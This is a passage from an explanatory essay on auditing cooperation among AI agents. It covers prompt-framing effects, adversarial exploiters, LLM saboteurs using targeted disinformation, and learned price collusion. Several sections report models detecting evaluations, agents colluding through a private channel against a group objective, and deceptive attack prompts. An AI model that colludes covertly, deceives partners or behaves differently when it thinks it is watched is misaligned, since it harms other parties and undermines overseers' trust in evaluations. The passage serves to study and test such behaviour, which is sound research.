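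For comparison, the most and least cooperative of the 25 models Affonso tested were 70 points apart. The two experiments differ in other ways, but a ranking of models based on a single prompt could depend on that prompt's layout.

The story around the game can also change a model's choices. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that models cooperate 31 percentage points more when a game is about sharing between friends than when it is about business. This is after reducing the models' measured sensitivity to framing by 30 per cent as a precaution. The estimate uses reconstructed rates from published work, not new runs, and pools four games. In one of them, cooperating earns more whatever the partner does, so the figure doesn't measure only willingness to give something up.

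Sometimes the prompt suggests an answer. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) tested pre-filled choices in two social dilemmas. Models followed the pre-filled choice more when the prompt worded it as an instruction than as a permission, and this wording mattered more than which model was tested. If the pre-filled choice is the cooperative one, an evaluator may mistake a model that is following the prompt for one that is cooperating.

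Neutral labels remove some of these influences, but the evaluator should also vary which label belongs to which action. In the prompts that Tewolde and colleagues print, A0 is the cooperative action in three of the four games, so a model that habitually chose the first option would appear cooperative in those games. Affonso randomised the labels to avoid this. A good report also gives results for several equivalent prompts, including the highest and lowest cooperation rates.

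### Trained to be agreeable

Developers usually tune a chat model to follow instructions and give answers that people find helpful. The model may then go along with whatever its partner seems to want. With a friendly partner this looks like cooperation, but a selfish partner can exploit it.

SODE, the benchmark by Jung and colleagues, looks for this weakness. It compares two small instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with three small reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Each played 30-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against scripted partners, some generous and some extortionate, with 50 games per partner. Jung and colleagues also tested the models in single rounds:

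| Average for each group | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with generous partners minus cooperation with extortionate ones | −0.03 | +0.29 |
| Cooperation after mutual cooperation minus cooperation after being exploited | −0.07 | +0.49 |
| Cooperation in a single round, with no information about the partner's reputation | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The instruction-tuned models treated generous and extortionate partners almost alike. Llama even cooperated more often after its partner had exploited it than after mutual cooperation. Jung and colleagues call this passive compliance, and the first two rows support that description.

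The third row is harder to explain by general agreeableness, because agreeable models should cooperate with strangers, and these did so only a fifth of the time. The problem seems to be more that they don't respond to how a partner behaves than that they are agreeable in any game. The single-round result also fits poorly with Jung and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models chase short-term gains, because these models cooperated 60 per cent of the time even though defecting always earns more in a single round.

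The longer games provide better evidence of short-sightedness. In one round, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B wrote that if its partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is always more. That is correct for a single round, but it ignores how the partner will respond in the remaining rounds.

Jung and colleagues' reminder to consider the total payoff widened the gap between this model's cooperation with generous and with extortionate partners from 0.53 to 0.80, so its short-sightedness was partly a property of the prompt. (Their summary table sets the 0.80 beside the 0.29 average for all three reasoning models, which makes the improvement look larger than it was.)

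SODE doesn't isolate the effect of helpfulness training, because its models also differ in size, developer and training data. Affonso's results have the same limitation. He found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size or reasoning ability did. Four leading Anthropic models cooperated 69.0 to 71.5 per cent of the time. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. Training is a likely cause of these differences, but the comparison can't show which part of it matters. Testing the same model before and after helpfulness training would be more informative.

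An evaluator can test a finished model for agreeableness by reversing the framing so that agreeing harms the group. For example, a partner might politely ask to take more than its share of a common stock. A model that agrees to this request, and also cooperates when its partner proposes restraint, is probably just going along with its partner.

The evaluator should also reverse whether doing nothing counts as cooperating or defecting. Affonso cites experiments on moral decisions in which models tuned on human feedback showed a bias of 45 percentage points towards inaction, compared with 5 points in people. A model with this bias might look restrained in a fishery, where cooperating means leaving fish alone, and selfish in a public goods game, where it means paying in. If the public goods game instead starts with the money in the common fund and lets players withdraw it, doing nothing becomes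 the cooperative choice, although the payoffs are the same.

### Does the model know it is a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave as it predicts its developers want. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can often detect when they are being evaluated. A bare payoff table probably makes a test easy to recognise, because few users ask an assistant to choose between A0 and A1 for points.

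There is less evidence that recognition changes cooperation in these games. Jung and colleagues told models either that their choice was anonymous or that future opponents would see it. Reasoning models cooperated 11.6 percentage points more when their choice was public, and instruction-tuned models 3.9 points more. But a public choice also affects a player's reputation, which gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of being evaluated.

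A more direct test would put the same incentives into ordinary work. For example, two coding agents could share a limited computing budget, so that an agent that reserves more than it needs finishes sooner but delays the other. The evaluator could have separate copies of the model estimate how likely each setting is to be a test, then compare cooperation between settings with higher and lower estimates. The copies should be separate because asking the agents themselves may lead them to treat the setting as a test.

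If the agents cooperate less in the realistic version, they may not have noticed that their choices affected anyone else. The evaluator can check this by asking them afterwards how each option would have affected the other agent.

### What survives a change of wording?

Differences between models can persist when a game is reworded, even if their exact cooperation rates change. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) presented a public goods game in technical terms and then as a community project in which members make investments. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens in the original version and 18.8 in the retelling. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed somewhat more in the retelling, but still defected far more than Llama did. The retelling had only one run, compared with five for the original, so this evidence is encouraging but not strong.

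Models may also respond similarly to incentives when the prompt is reworded. In the public goods games of *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, all three models cooperated more when the fund multiplied contributions by a larger factor, in both English and Vietnamese. But cooperation often fell faster over the ten rounds in Vietnamese. The shared pattern is some evidence that models respond to incentives, but a forecast of how long cooperation will last would depend on the language.

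In CoopEval, one-shot defection held across five newer models and four games with different descriptions, so it is unlikely to depend on how one game was described. It could still depend on the instruction to maximise points, which all the prompts shared. The finding that a fuller history reduces cooperation is less secure because, as Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge, the cause may be the way they wrote out the history, which nests each partner's record inside another's. Contracts have a large advantage over repetition, but this result would be more convincing if it held with several descriptions of each rule.

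### Measuring the parts of cooperation

Participants in the 2025 Cooperative AI Summer Retreat and colleagues argue that toy games can't provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world. Results from simple games may not generalise, and in complex games it is hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning ability. They also warn that an agent may seem cooperative because it is too bad at pursuing its own goal to exploit others, and evaluators may wrongly take this as evidence that it is safe.

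GPT-4o's behaviour in CoopEval fits this argument, since the model sometimes cooperated at random after identifying the action that would earn more. But incompetence can also make agents look less cooperative than they are. GPT-5.2 often failed to find the better outcome in a Stag Hunt, where even a selfish player does best by cooperating if the other player cooperates. It also often defected in the first round of repeated public goods games and Traveller's Dilemmas, although the prospect of later rounds could make cooperation worthwhile.

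The retreat participants and their colleagues propose measuring separate properties of agents instead, in five groups: basic motives, such as altruism and how much the agent values the future; understanding of itself and others; communication and commitments; responses to social norms; and strategic skill. Researchers would study how each property affects the outcome when agents interact, and how strongly a particular agent has it. GovSim's universalization experiment is an example of studying a property's effect on outcomes.

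For properties such as deception, evaluators separate what an agent can do from what it tends to do. They can test one property with many different tasks, so the result depends less on a single wording. It may also be easier to make these tasks look unlike tests.

The approach depends on choosing and defining the right properties. The group acknowledges that earlier results might lose their value if researchers have neglected or misunderstood an important property. An agent may also show a property in one group of agents but not in another. A test of altruism still needs a prompt, so evaluators would have to vary its wording just as they would for a Prisoner's Dilemma.

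The group still thinks simulations are useful for testing predictions based on the separate measurements. Suppose the measurements indicate that an agent cares only about its own payoff, values future rounds and predicts its partners well. It should then defect in a one-shot dilemma, cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner it is likely to meet again, and defect once that partner stops retaliating. If it cooperates in the one-shot dilemma, the evaluators have either measured one of these properties badly or missed another that matters.

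## How is an adversarial audit of cooperation designed?

Each test described so far removes one possible cause of cooperation. An adversarial audit combines these tests and adds a search for profitable defections. The auditor tries to refute the claim that the agents cooperate, and the claim gains support only if good attempts fail.

### Claim, rivals, predictions

The audit starts from a claim that a result could contradict. Suppose a team has trained pairs of agents on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and the agents cooperate in nearly every round. A testable claim would be that agents trained by this method, each only on its own payoff, become conditional cooperators. "The agents cooperate" is too vague. The team should also state the claim's scope, which here is two players, a discount factor of 0.9, and partners that may come from other training runs.

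The auditor then lists everything else that could have produced the same record. For each rival explanation, the auditor chooses one intervention and writes down what the agents should do if they are conditional cooperators and what they should do if the rival explanation is right:

| Confound | Intervention | If the agents are conditional cooperators | If the confound explains the result |
|---|---|---|---|
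| Shared reward | Retrain each agent on its own payoff only | They learn to cooperate again | They learn to defect |
| No real chance to defect | Add the missing action or give agents practice with it, then let them go on learning with their usual partners | They try it, lose their partners' cooperation and stop | They keep using it |
| Favourable network | Let everyone play everyone, with past moves visible, and resume learning | Defectors earn no more than cooperators | Defectors earn more, and cooperation declines |
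| Short horizon | Lengthen the episodes and the training | The first defection does not move earlier | Defection appears, or starts earlier as training continues |
| Conventions among training partners | Rematch agents from different runs | Cooperation stays about as high | Cooperation drops, and returns if a program translates the signals |
| Wording of the prompt (language models) | Reword the game and swap the labels | Choices stay about the same | Choices follow the wording |

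The predictions should be numerical and written down before the test. Otherwise, if cooperation falls from 90 to 60 per cent after a reward ablation, supporters and critics of the claim can both cite the result as evidence. If the auditor has predicted that at least eight of ten retrained pairs will cooperate in 80 per cent of rounds, the result either meets that threshold or doesn't.

The choice of test scenarios also belongs in the plan. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (multi-agent reinforcement learning), Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of four algorithms on 14 maps of a StarCraft benchmark. QMIX beat VDN on the full set, but the difference disappeared on a selection that seemed reasonable, with two easy, two medium and two hard maps.

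Some of these interventions require retraining because they test what the agents would learn under other conditions. For the others, such as rematching, the auditor freezes the policies. If the agents kept learning, the auditor couldn't tell whether they already knew how to handle a new partner or learned to during the test. Freezing should stop changes to the network's weights but not affect the agent's memory of the current game, including any notes a language model keeps, because the agent needs that memory to retaliate.

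### What could a defector gain?

To find the most profitable way for an agent to defect, the auditor measures exploitability, which is the value of the agent's best response minus the value of its current play, with the other agents' policies held fixed. None of the interventions in the table involves this search.

In the standard matrix with a discount factor of 0.9, a player earns the following totals over an endless game:

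| The player's policy | Against tit-for-tat | Against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 | 30 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5/(1 − 0.81) = 26.3 | 7.7/(1 − 0.81) = 40.5 |
| Always defect | 5 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 14 | 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 |

The alternating player earns 5 and 0 in turn against tit-for-tat, and 5 and 3 in turn against the unconditional cooperator. No strategy does better against tit-for-tat than steady cooperation. Even a player that defects once and then cooperates for good ends with 29.3. Two tit-for-tat players therefore have an exploitability of 0, and two unconditional cooperators have an exploitability of 50 − 30 = 20. The two pairs differ in exploitability even though their records of cooperation are identical.

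Low exploitability is not enough to establish cooperation. Two players that always defect earn 10 each, and neither can gain by changing its policy, so their exploitability is also 0. Two agents with no defect action also have an exploitability of 0, but it rises once that action is added. The auditor should therefore report exploitability alongside the agents' returns.

High exploitability, in turn, counts against the agents only if the claim is that they can protect themselves against defectors.

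### Training an exploiter

The auditor can calculate the best response in a matrix game, but usually trains an exploiter to search for it in a richer environment. The auditor freezes every agent except one and replaces that one with a new learner, which receives only its own reward. The frozen agents are a fixed part of the new learner's environment, so the auditor can use an ordinary single-agent learning method to search for the best response. After training, the auditor measures what the exploiter earns and subtracts what the original agent earned in the same position.

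The difference is only a lower bound on exploitability, because the best response earns at least as much as the policy the exploiter found. If the exploiter gains nothing, the agents may be hard to exploit, or the exploiter may have learned badly.

A search can easily miss an exploit. If the discount factor is changed to 0.6, steady cooperation with tit-for-tat earns 7.5 and steady defection earns 6.5. An auditor who tried only a script that always defects would report that defection doesn't help. But alternating between defection and cooperation earns 7.8, so the pair is exploitable.

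Auditors should therefore use several exploiters with different learning methods and starting points, plus a few scripted ones. It makes sense to first test each exploiter against an unconditional cooperator, where it should find nearly the full gain of 20. The final measurement needs fresh episodes, because if the auditor picks the best of twenty exploiters by score and reports that same score, some of the apparent gain will be luck.

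A trained exploiter can also be better informed than any partner the agents will meet, because it practises against the same frozen policies for thousands of episodes. An audit should therefore report how many episodes the exploiter needed to find a weakness, because one found in fifty episodes is more worrying than one that takes half a million.

### Six agents and one resource

In *Learning to Contest*, Savcı (2026) used trained exploiters to audit groups of agents that share a resource fairly. Six agents interact for 100 steps, with one unit of the resource available at each step. Every agent either claims the unit or yields. A lone claimer takes all of it. If several agents claim, a fraction c is lost and they split the rest. If nobody claims, the unit goes to the agent that has received the least so far.

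A group that always yields shares the resource perfectly, but a single defector can then take everything. If another agent contests a lone claimer, each gets (1 − c)/2, where c is the fraction of the resource lost in the contest. Without the contest, the claimer would get 1 and the other agent nothing. With c = 0.5, each gets a quarter of the resource. Knowing when to contest is difficult, and contesting when nobody is defecting wastes part of the resource.

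Savcı measures exploitation with a free-ride ratio, which is the defector's share of everything the group received divided by its fair share of one sixth. A ratio of 1 is fair, and 6 means that the defector took everything. One set of groups trained against a fixed defector that always claims. Another set trained in a "league", where the group practises against all the exploiters found so far. A new exploiter then learns to beat the group and joins the pool. After training, Savcı froze each group and trained a new exploiter against it for 768,000 episodes (1,500 updates of 512 episodes each).

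| Fraction lost in a contest (c) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group trained against a fixed defector, facing a new exploiter | 1.90 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.24 |
| Group trained in the league, facing a new exploiter | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.51 | 1.20 |
| Group trained in the league, facing a script that always claims | 1.28 | 1.72 | 2.29 | 3.93 |

Training against learned exploiters clearly helped. At c = 0.9, a new exploiter took 20 per cent of what a league-trained group received and 37 per cent of what the other group received. Two simpler schemes that also used adapting opponents did about as well as the league at the two lower values of c, so the league is probably not essential.

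At c = 0.5 and c = 0.9, the exploiters claimed almost nothing in the first three quarters of an episode, then claimed in about 65 per cent of the steps in the last quarter, when the others had little time left to respond. An auditor who recorded only the first 75 steps would have seen hardly any exploitation.

Savcı takes the last row of the table to show that the groups deter defectors that respond to incentives, but are not immune to a defector that ignores punishment. That is plausible, but a ratio of 3.93 doesn't establish that the defector gained. Suppose that at c = 0.9 it claims alone in 4 steps and one other agent contests it in the remaining 96. The defector gets 4 + 96 × 0.05 = 8.8 units out of a total of 13.6, which is a ratio of 3.9. The ratio is high because the defector took most of a much smaller total, but it is worse off than in a fair group, where it would have received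 16.7 units.

The free-ride ratio therefore measures something different from exploitability, which depends on the defector's own income. For the trained exploiters, multiplying the average ratio by the average amount delivered gives an income of roughly 19 to 21 units, a gain of about 3 or 4 units. An audit should report both measures, since a defector that ruins the group without profiting is also a problem.

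Savcı's tests of earlier methods for training fair agents show why the group's own returns matter as well. Groups trained with a method called GGF wasted nothing and shared equally until an exploiter joined and took everything. Another method, SOTO, produced a ratio of exactly 1 because every member of the group claimed all the time, which destroyed 90 per cent of the resource at c = 0.9.

These results are evidence about resistance to free-riders, not about whether selfish agents learn to cooperate, because the league-trained agents share one policy and are rewarded for a high average income among cooperators and small differences between them. Retraining them with private rewards would test the second question separately.

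### A patient attacker

In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) searched for profitable defections among language models. They changed the rules of the board game Diplomacy so that each year, each of the seven players scores the number of supply centres it holds minus the number of its military units. All the players can score well by disarming, but a disarmed player is easy to conquer.

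Games between copies of GPT-4 would have impressed an evaluator who looked at nothing else, because the copies mostly disarmed and achieved the highest welfare of the models tested. Mukobi and colleagues then replaced one player with an exploiter. It played like the GPT-4 agent until the other players had ten units or fewer between them, or until three years had passed. It then switched to a policy that other researchers had trained to conquer territory in the ordinary game. Once it held more than ten centres, or when two years remained, it disarmed and collected points.

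One such defector was enough to exploit the other players. They failed to defend themselves and kept attributing peaceful motives to the defector long after it began attacking.

Mukobi and colleagues had first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, which worked much less well. If they had stopped there, they would have underestimated how exploitable the agents were. The exploiter's waiting to attack also matters, because the other players were still armed in the first year.

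Mukobi and colleagues also tested pairs of exploiters, and defined a pair's exploitability as the smaller of its two members' gains. Pairs scored lower than single exploiters. But they conquered more of the map and had to share it, and they weren't designed to work together, so their lower score doesn't mean that the group resisted them better. The researchers ran only one game for each set of exploiters, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain.

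### Improving the attack

Attackers built on language models can improve through revised prompts instead of training. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) uses this approach in a simulated market with 18 traders, all built on DeepSeek-V3. Each trader can produce only one of three goods and benefits only from consuming the other two. A trader that accepts an offer can take the goods and deliver nothing in return.

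Ng and Shen compared eight sets of rules over 200 rounds while adding up to 16 saboteurs that followed a fixed program. Honest traders did best with a mediator. If both sides of a trade hand it to the mediator, the exchange goes through and neither side can cheat. Ng and Shen then attacked the mediated market with saboteurs built on the same language model, and rewrote the saboteurs' prompt five times.

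| Version of the attack | Change in honest traders' total utility, compared with the fixed program |
|---|---|
| 1: basic sabotage | +14.0% |
| 2: general disinformation | −4.3% |
| 3: lies tied to real trades | −6.7% |
| 4: attacks on well-connected traders | −2.4% |
| 5: lies to both partners in a trade | −2.4% |
| 6: invented motives for real trades, plus bait offers | −13.3% |

Someone who tried only the first version might have concluded that clever saboteurs help the market. The sixth was much more harmful because it combined facts the traders could check with accusations they couldn't. A saboteur might cite a real trade and add that the partner was saving its best prices for somebody else. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest traders fell from 1,912 to 1,367, and a seventh version might do even more damage.

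Ng and Shen conclude that the market can be "bent but not broken". Their evidence supports this for the six attacks they tried, but they ran each version only once, so the smaller differences between versions may be due to chance. The percentages also compare one kind of attacker with another, so they don't show how much an attacked market differs from a peaceful one.

The audit also tests the mediator more than the traders, because the prompts told every trader that it had no obligation to cooperate, and a mediated trade leaves no chance to defect. The saboteurs tried to hurt honest traders whether or not they profited from it, so the figures measure damage rather than exploitability.

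### When some members work against the rest

An audit can also miss a problem when some agents cooperate very well with each other at the others' expense. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls this collusion and measures it against a stated objective for the whole group. In one of its environments, agents divide up software tasks and an explicit formula scores the result, so an auditor can calculate the best possible score. The group's regret is how far its score falls below that.

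They also calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. This is exploitability for a single decision. If two colluders could each have gained 1 more point and the other agents 3 more each, the colluders have an advantage of 2.

Nakamura and colleagues looked for collusion that nobody requested by giving two randomly chosen agents a private channel and leaving their instructions unchanged. They also ran the same tasks without the channel, using 19 models and ten random seeds. The channel increased the pair's advantage in 11 of the 19 models. This is weak evidence, because if the channel had no effect and increases and decreases were equally likely, at least 11 models would show an increase about one time in three. When the prompt told the pair to maximise its own joint reward, the advantage increased in 15 models. At least that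 many increases would happen by chance about one time in a hundred.

The average results show the same pattern. When the pair had no instruction to collude, the channel raised its advantage by 0.31, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on actions. The effect on messages was clearer, as a language model that rated them for signs of collusion from 0 to 5 gave scores 0.51 higher with the channel (interval 0.35 to 0.71).

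For GPT-4.1-mini, Nakamura and colleagues extended the test to 50 seeds and also found a higher advantage, by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30). They note that they chose this model because it had already shown a large effect, so the result needs a fresh test. They also acknowledge that the channel adds both secrecy and extra capacity to communicate. Giving the same two agents an extra channel that everyone can read would help separate these effects.

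### Does the audit catch known cases?

An auditor can test the audit on agents whose design is known. For the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a colleague might prepare hand-written tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators, agents without a defect action, and agents whose training reward included half of their partner's payoff. All of them cooperate with each other. The colleague hides which is which, and the auditor runs the full procedure on every pair. The exploiter should gain 20 from the unconditional cooperators and nothing from tit-for-tat, and the agents trained with a shared reward should defect after the reward ablation.

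The results show how strongly a pass indicates that an agent is a genuine conditional cooperator. Suppose the audit passes 90 per cent of genuine cooperators and 30 per cent of confounded agents. If an agent had a 50 per cent chance of being genuine before the audit, a pass raises that chance to 75 per cent.

Savcı's study includes known cases of this kind. Groups scripted to yield had a free-ride ratio of 6, as expected. At c = 1, where a contest destroys the whole unit, groups scripted to punish in the style of grim trigger or tit-for-tat held trained exploiters to a ratio of exactly 1.0 and wasted nothing. League-trained groups allowed a ratio of about 1.8. The audit could therefore identify a well-defended group.

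In Nakamura and colleagues' study, the agents instructed to collude serve as known cases, but some of them failed to achieve their goals. In a simulated hospital network, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies reliably succeeded. Coalitions made up only of departments often did not, because they had too few useful actions, so finding no sign of collusion among departments means little. Nakamura and colleagues also had three people rate 36 of the transcripts. The rating model's rankings agreed fairly well with theirs on whether collusion occurred (a rank correlation of 0.67), but less well on two more specific questions about manipulating others (0.37 and 0.42).

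Both studies plant a known behaviour. Planting a confound, such as a shared reward, makes the audit harder because the auditor then has to find out why the agents cooperate as well as whether they do.

### Two confounds at once

Changing one thing at a time can fail when two confounds are present and either is enough to produce cooperation. In the three-season fishery, suppose the crews pool their catch and also have nets that hold only 25 fish. Selfish crews end up with these catches:

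| | Crews pool the catch | Each crew keeps its own catch |
|---|---|---|
| Nets hold 25 fish | 75 each | 75 each |
| Nets hold 50 fish | 75 each | 50 each, no fish left |

If the auditor stops the pooling, the small nets still protect the stock. If the auditor restores the pooling and enlarges the nets, pooling makes restraint the better choice. Each test appears to rule out one explanation, so the auditor may conclude that the crews have learned restraint. They haven't, but the auditor can discover this only by stopping the pooling and enlarging the nets in the same test.

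Four confounds can be present or absent in 16 combinations, which may be too many to train. A smaller plan has six conditions: the original set-up, one with all four confounds removed, and four that each put a single confound back. If cooperation disappears when all four are removed, the last four conditions show which confounds can produce it alone. They don't reveal pairs that produce cooperation only in combination, so if no single confound restores it, the auditor should test the six pairs.

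If agents fail to cooperate when all supports are removed, the audit still needs a positive control, because removing several supports at once may make the task too hard to learn.

### How many training runs?

If the claim is about a training method, the unit of evidence is the training run. A thousand episodes with one frozen pair of agents measure that pair precisely, but provide little evidence about what the method would produce with another random seed. Ten exploiters trained against the same pair are also evidence about only one run.

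Suppose an auditor trains ten pairs and finds no failure. A method that fails in 26 per cent of runs would produce ten runs without a failure about one time in twenty, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 26 per cent. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent takes 29 runs without a failure, and lowering it to 5 per cent takes 59. These figures assume that the audit catches every failure. If it catches only 70 per cent of them, the limit after ten runs with no detected failure rises to about 37 per cent.

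When there are few runs, only a large difference can be distinguished from chance. If all ten original pairs cooperate and six of the ten retrained pairs do, chance would produce a split this lopsided about 4 per cent of the time. If seven of the retrained pairs cooperate, the figure is 11 per cent.

Gorsane and colleagues recommend ten independent training runs as the default for research on cooperative teams. Of the 75 papers they examined, published between 2016 and 2022, a third gave no measure of uncertainty. Training is expensive, so researchers often have to settle for fewer runs, but their claims should then be correspondingly modest.

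### Reporting what went wrong

The report should give the result of every run as well as the average. In Savcı's audit of a third fairness method, FEN, most runs at c = 0.5 produced groups that let a defector take nearly everything, while a few produced groups that contested every unit. The average ratio falls between these two outcomes and describes neither kind of group.

Failures also help show where a claim holds. When Savcı moved policies trained in groups of six into groups of 24, a lone defector at c = 0.9 took 37 per cent of the resource against a fair share of 4 per cent, a ratio of 8.8. The agents had become slow to notice one defector among so many. When the same proportion of agents defected as in the small groups, the policies worked as well as before. The result therefore narrows the claim to settings where defectors are not too rare, a limit that a report on groups of six alone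 would not have shown.

An auditor should classify inconclusive tests separately from passes and failures. A test is inconclusive if the exploiter can't beat even an unconditional cooperator, or if training broke down in a reward ablation. If these tests count as passes, the weakest audits will produce the best results. The report should list both the inconclusive tests and the successful attacks, with their prompts, scripts and training budgets, so that other auditors can start from the strongest attack found so far.

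## What did an audit of price-setting algorithms find?

One audit of this kind examined programs that set prices for competing sellers. Two sellers cooperate when both keep their prices high. Each gives up the customers it could win by undercutting the other, and both earn more as a result. Buyers pay more, so regulators want to prevent this form of cooperation.

The standard model has two sellers of similar products, each with a cost of 1 per unit. Customers choose one of the products or buy nothing. If each seller charges whatever earns it the most against the other's current price, both end up at about 1.47, the competitive price. Their joint profit is highest when both charge about 1.93, the monopoly price. If these were the only two prices, a seller would earn the following per 100 potential customers:

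| | Rival charges 1.93 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.93 | 33.7 | 11.8 |
| Seller charges 1.47 | 36.8 | 22.3 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma between the sellers. Of the 100 customers, 94 buy something at the competitive price, but only 73 do at the higher monopoly price.

Economists usually call high prices collusion only if a threat of punishment makes undercutting unprofitable. Two sellers may also charge high prices because neither has discovered that undercutting is profitable. Buyers are equally badly off in both cases. But if one firm switches to a cleverer program, that program will undercut the other seller if ignorance kept prices high, whereas undercutting would still be unprofitable if a threat did.

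### Two sellers that learned to charge more

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two Q-learners compete in this market. Each seller chooses among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, and remembers only the two prices from the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, so each seller has a table of 3,375 values, one for each price in each situation. The discount factor is 0.95. The sellers try random prices less and less often, and a session ends when neither seller's preferred price in any situation has changed for 100,000 periods.

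The set-up avoids several confounds. The sellers have separate tables and separate profits, exchange no messages, and can undercut in any period. Even so, they earned about 85 per cent of the extra profit they could have gained by moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

Calvano and colleagues then removed the conditions that make punishment work. Sellers without memory can't retaliate, and their extra profit nearly disappeared. Sellers that care little about the future have little reason to fear retaliation, and the extra profit fell to 16 per cent when the discount factor was 0.35.

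In their best-known test, a forced deviation, they made one seller cut its price for a single period after training, to the level that would maximise its profit in that period. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. For example, the rival dropped its price from 1.78 to about 1.54, however large the first cut was. The deviation lost money in more than 95 per cent of cases and reduced the deviator's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average.

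After a small forced price cut, both sellers then charged even less than the cut price. Calvano and colleagues argue that this makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain if prices were simply drifting back to their earlier level.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

Other researchers had meanwhile found learners that charged high prices even when they could not retaliate. In response, *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) distinguished genuine from spurious collusion. Collusion is genuine if sellers keep prices high because undercutting would bring retaliation, and spurious if they are merely missing an opportunity to earn more.

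The audit compared two ways of exploring in a market where the products are identical, the cost is 1 and the monopoly price is 2. Sellers without memory that explored at random learned to charge about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Sellers that started with very optimistic value estimates, and explored only because each price they tried earned less than estimated, settled well above cost. The same happened when sellers had a memory but put little weight on future profits. These high prices are spurious, since no threat of punishment could have sustained them.

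Patient sellers with a memory also reached high prices when they explored at random, earning more than 80 per cent of the monopoly profit. Calvano and colleagues classify this collusion as genuine because the sellers punished forced price cuts and priced competitively when made impatient.

That classification relies heavily on the forced cut. Den Boer and colleagues had objected that policies which are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes can produce the same drop and return, so a proper test has to check every deviation. They did this for a market with only two prices. With 15 prices, there are far too many policies to check individually.

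### The same pattern in frozen policies

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the 2020 market for two million steps each. They then switched learning off and ran all their tests on the frozen policies.

The audit's collusion index measures price, from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price. The average pair scored 0.668, which corresponds to a price of about 1.775. The earlier experiment's figure of 85 per cent measures profit instead. Two sellers that both charge 1.775 capture about 86 per cent of the extra profit, so the audit reproduced the high prices almost exactly.

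The audit also reproduced the response to a forced price cut. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and prices returned to their old pattern in 1,006. The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92 per cent. Per 100 potential customers, the seller that cut its price gained 3.5 on average in the period of the cut and lost 20.8 afterwards. If the audit had stopped here, it would have supported the claim that these sellers punish undercutting.

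### A price rise gets the same response

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso next forced one seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. This sends customers to the rival, so the rival has nothing to punish. But in 960 pairs the rival cut its price, to about 1.51 on average, and prices then returned as before.

This excludes a rule that responds specifically to undercutting, but not one that punishes any departure from the usual prices, which can still make undercutting unprofitable. Epivent and Lambin had found the same response earlier. Calvano and colleagues replied that punishing price rises is compatible with genuine collusion, though they found it puzzling that sellers would learn to do this by trial and error. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) also forced prices down and up, averaged the results over 80 runs, and reported a slightly different response to a rise.

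The rival could also cut its price because it has learned little about unusual situations. In the 2020 experiment, each seller's table starts with what every price would earn against a rival that chooses at random. By that measure the best price is about 1.58, whatever the sellers charged before. A seller that had learned nothing about the situation after a forced cut or rise would therefore drop its price from 1.78 to 1.58, which would look like a punishment. This can't be the whole explanation, because Calvano and colleagues' sellers explored each table entry about 20 times on average and replied with prices somewhat below 1.58.

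A good control for this is to compare trained sellers with untrained ones. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, make this comparison in a market where sellers don't always change their prices at the same time. They record many reactions to price cuts before and after training and use a program to look for patterns of punishment. They report more collusion by this measure when sellers change prices at the same time more often, so training seems to affect the reactions.

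### Meeting a seller that really punishes

If the sellers had learned in general that undercutting brings retaliation, they should avoid undercutting any rival that retaliates. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this by pairing each trained seller with a grim-trigger script, which charges the competitive price forever after the first undercut. They started each game with both prices at the cooperative level because, from a random start, the script might have classified the first price as a defection and punished it immediately. It would then have been indistinguishable from a seller that always charges the competitive price.

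Of the 2,048 trained sellers, 1,577 (77 per cent) undercut the script within four periods and never returned to cooperation. Against nine scripted rivals, some of which never punished, the average collusion index was only 0.155.

The test therefore rules out a general ability to recognise and maintain a cooperative arrangement. It is weaker evidence about whether the sellers punish others, because a seller can punish undercutting without recognising that its own behaviour will be punished. Two strict punishers that had each learned a different "correct" price would also start a price war when they met.

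### Why prices always come back

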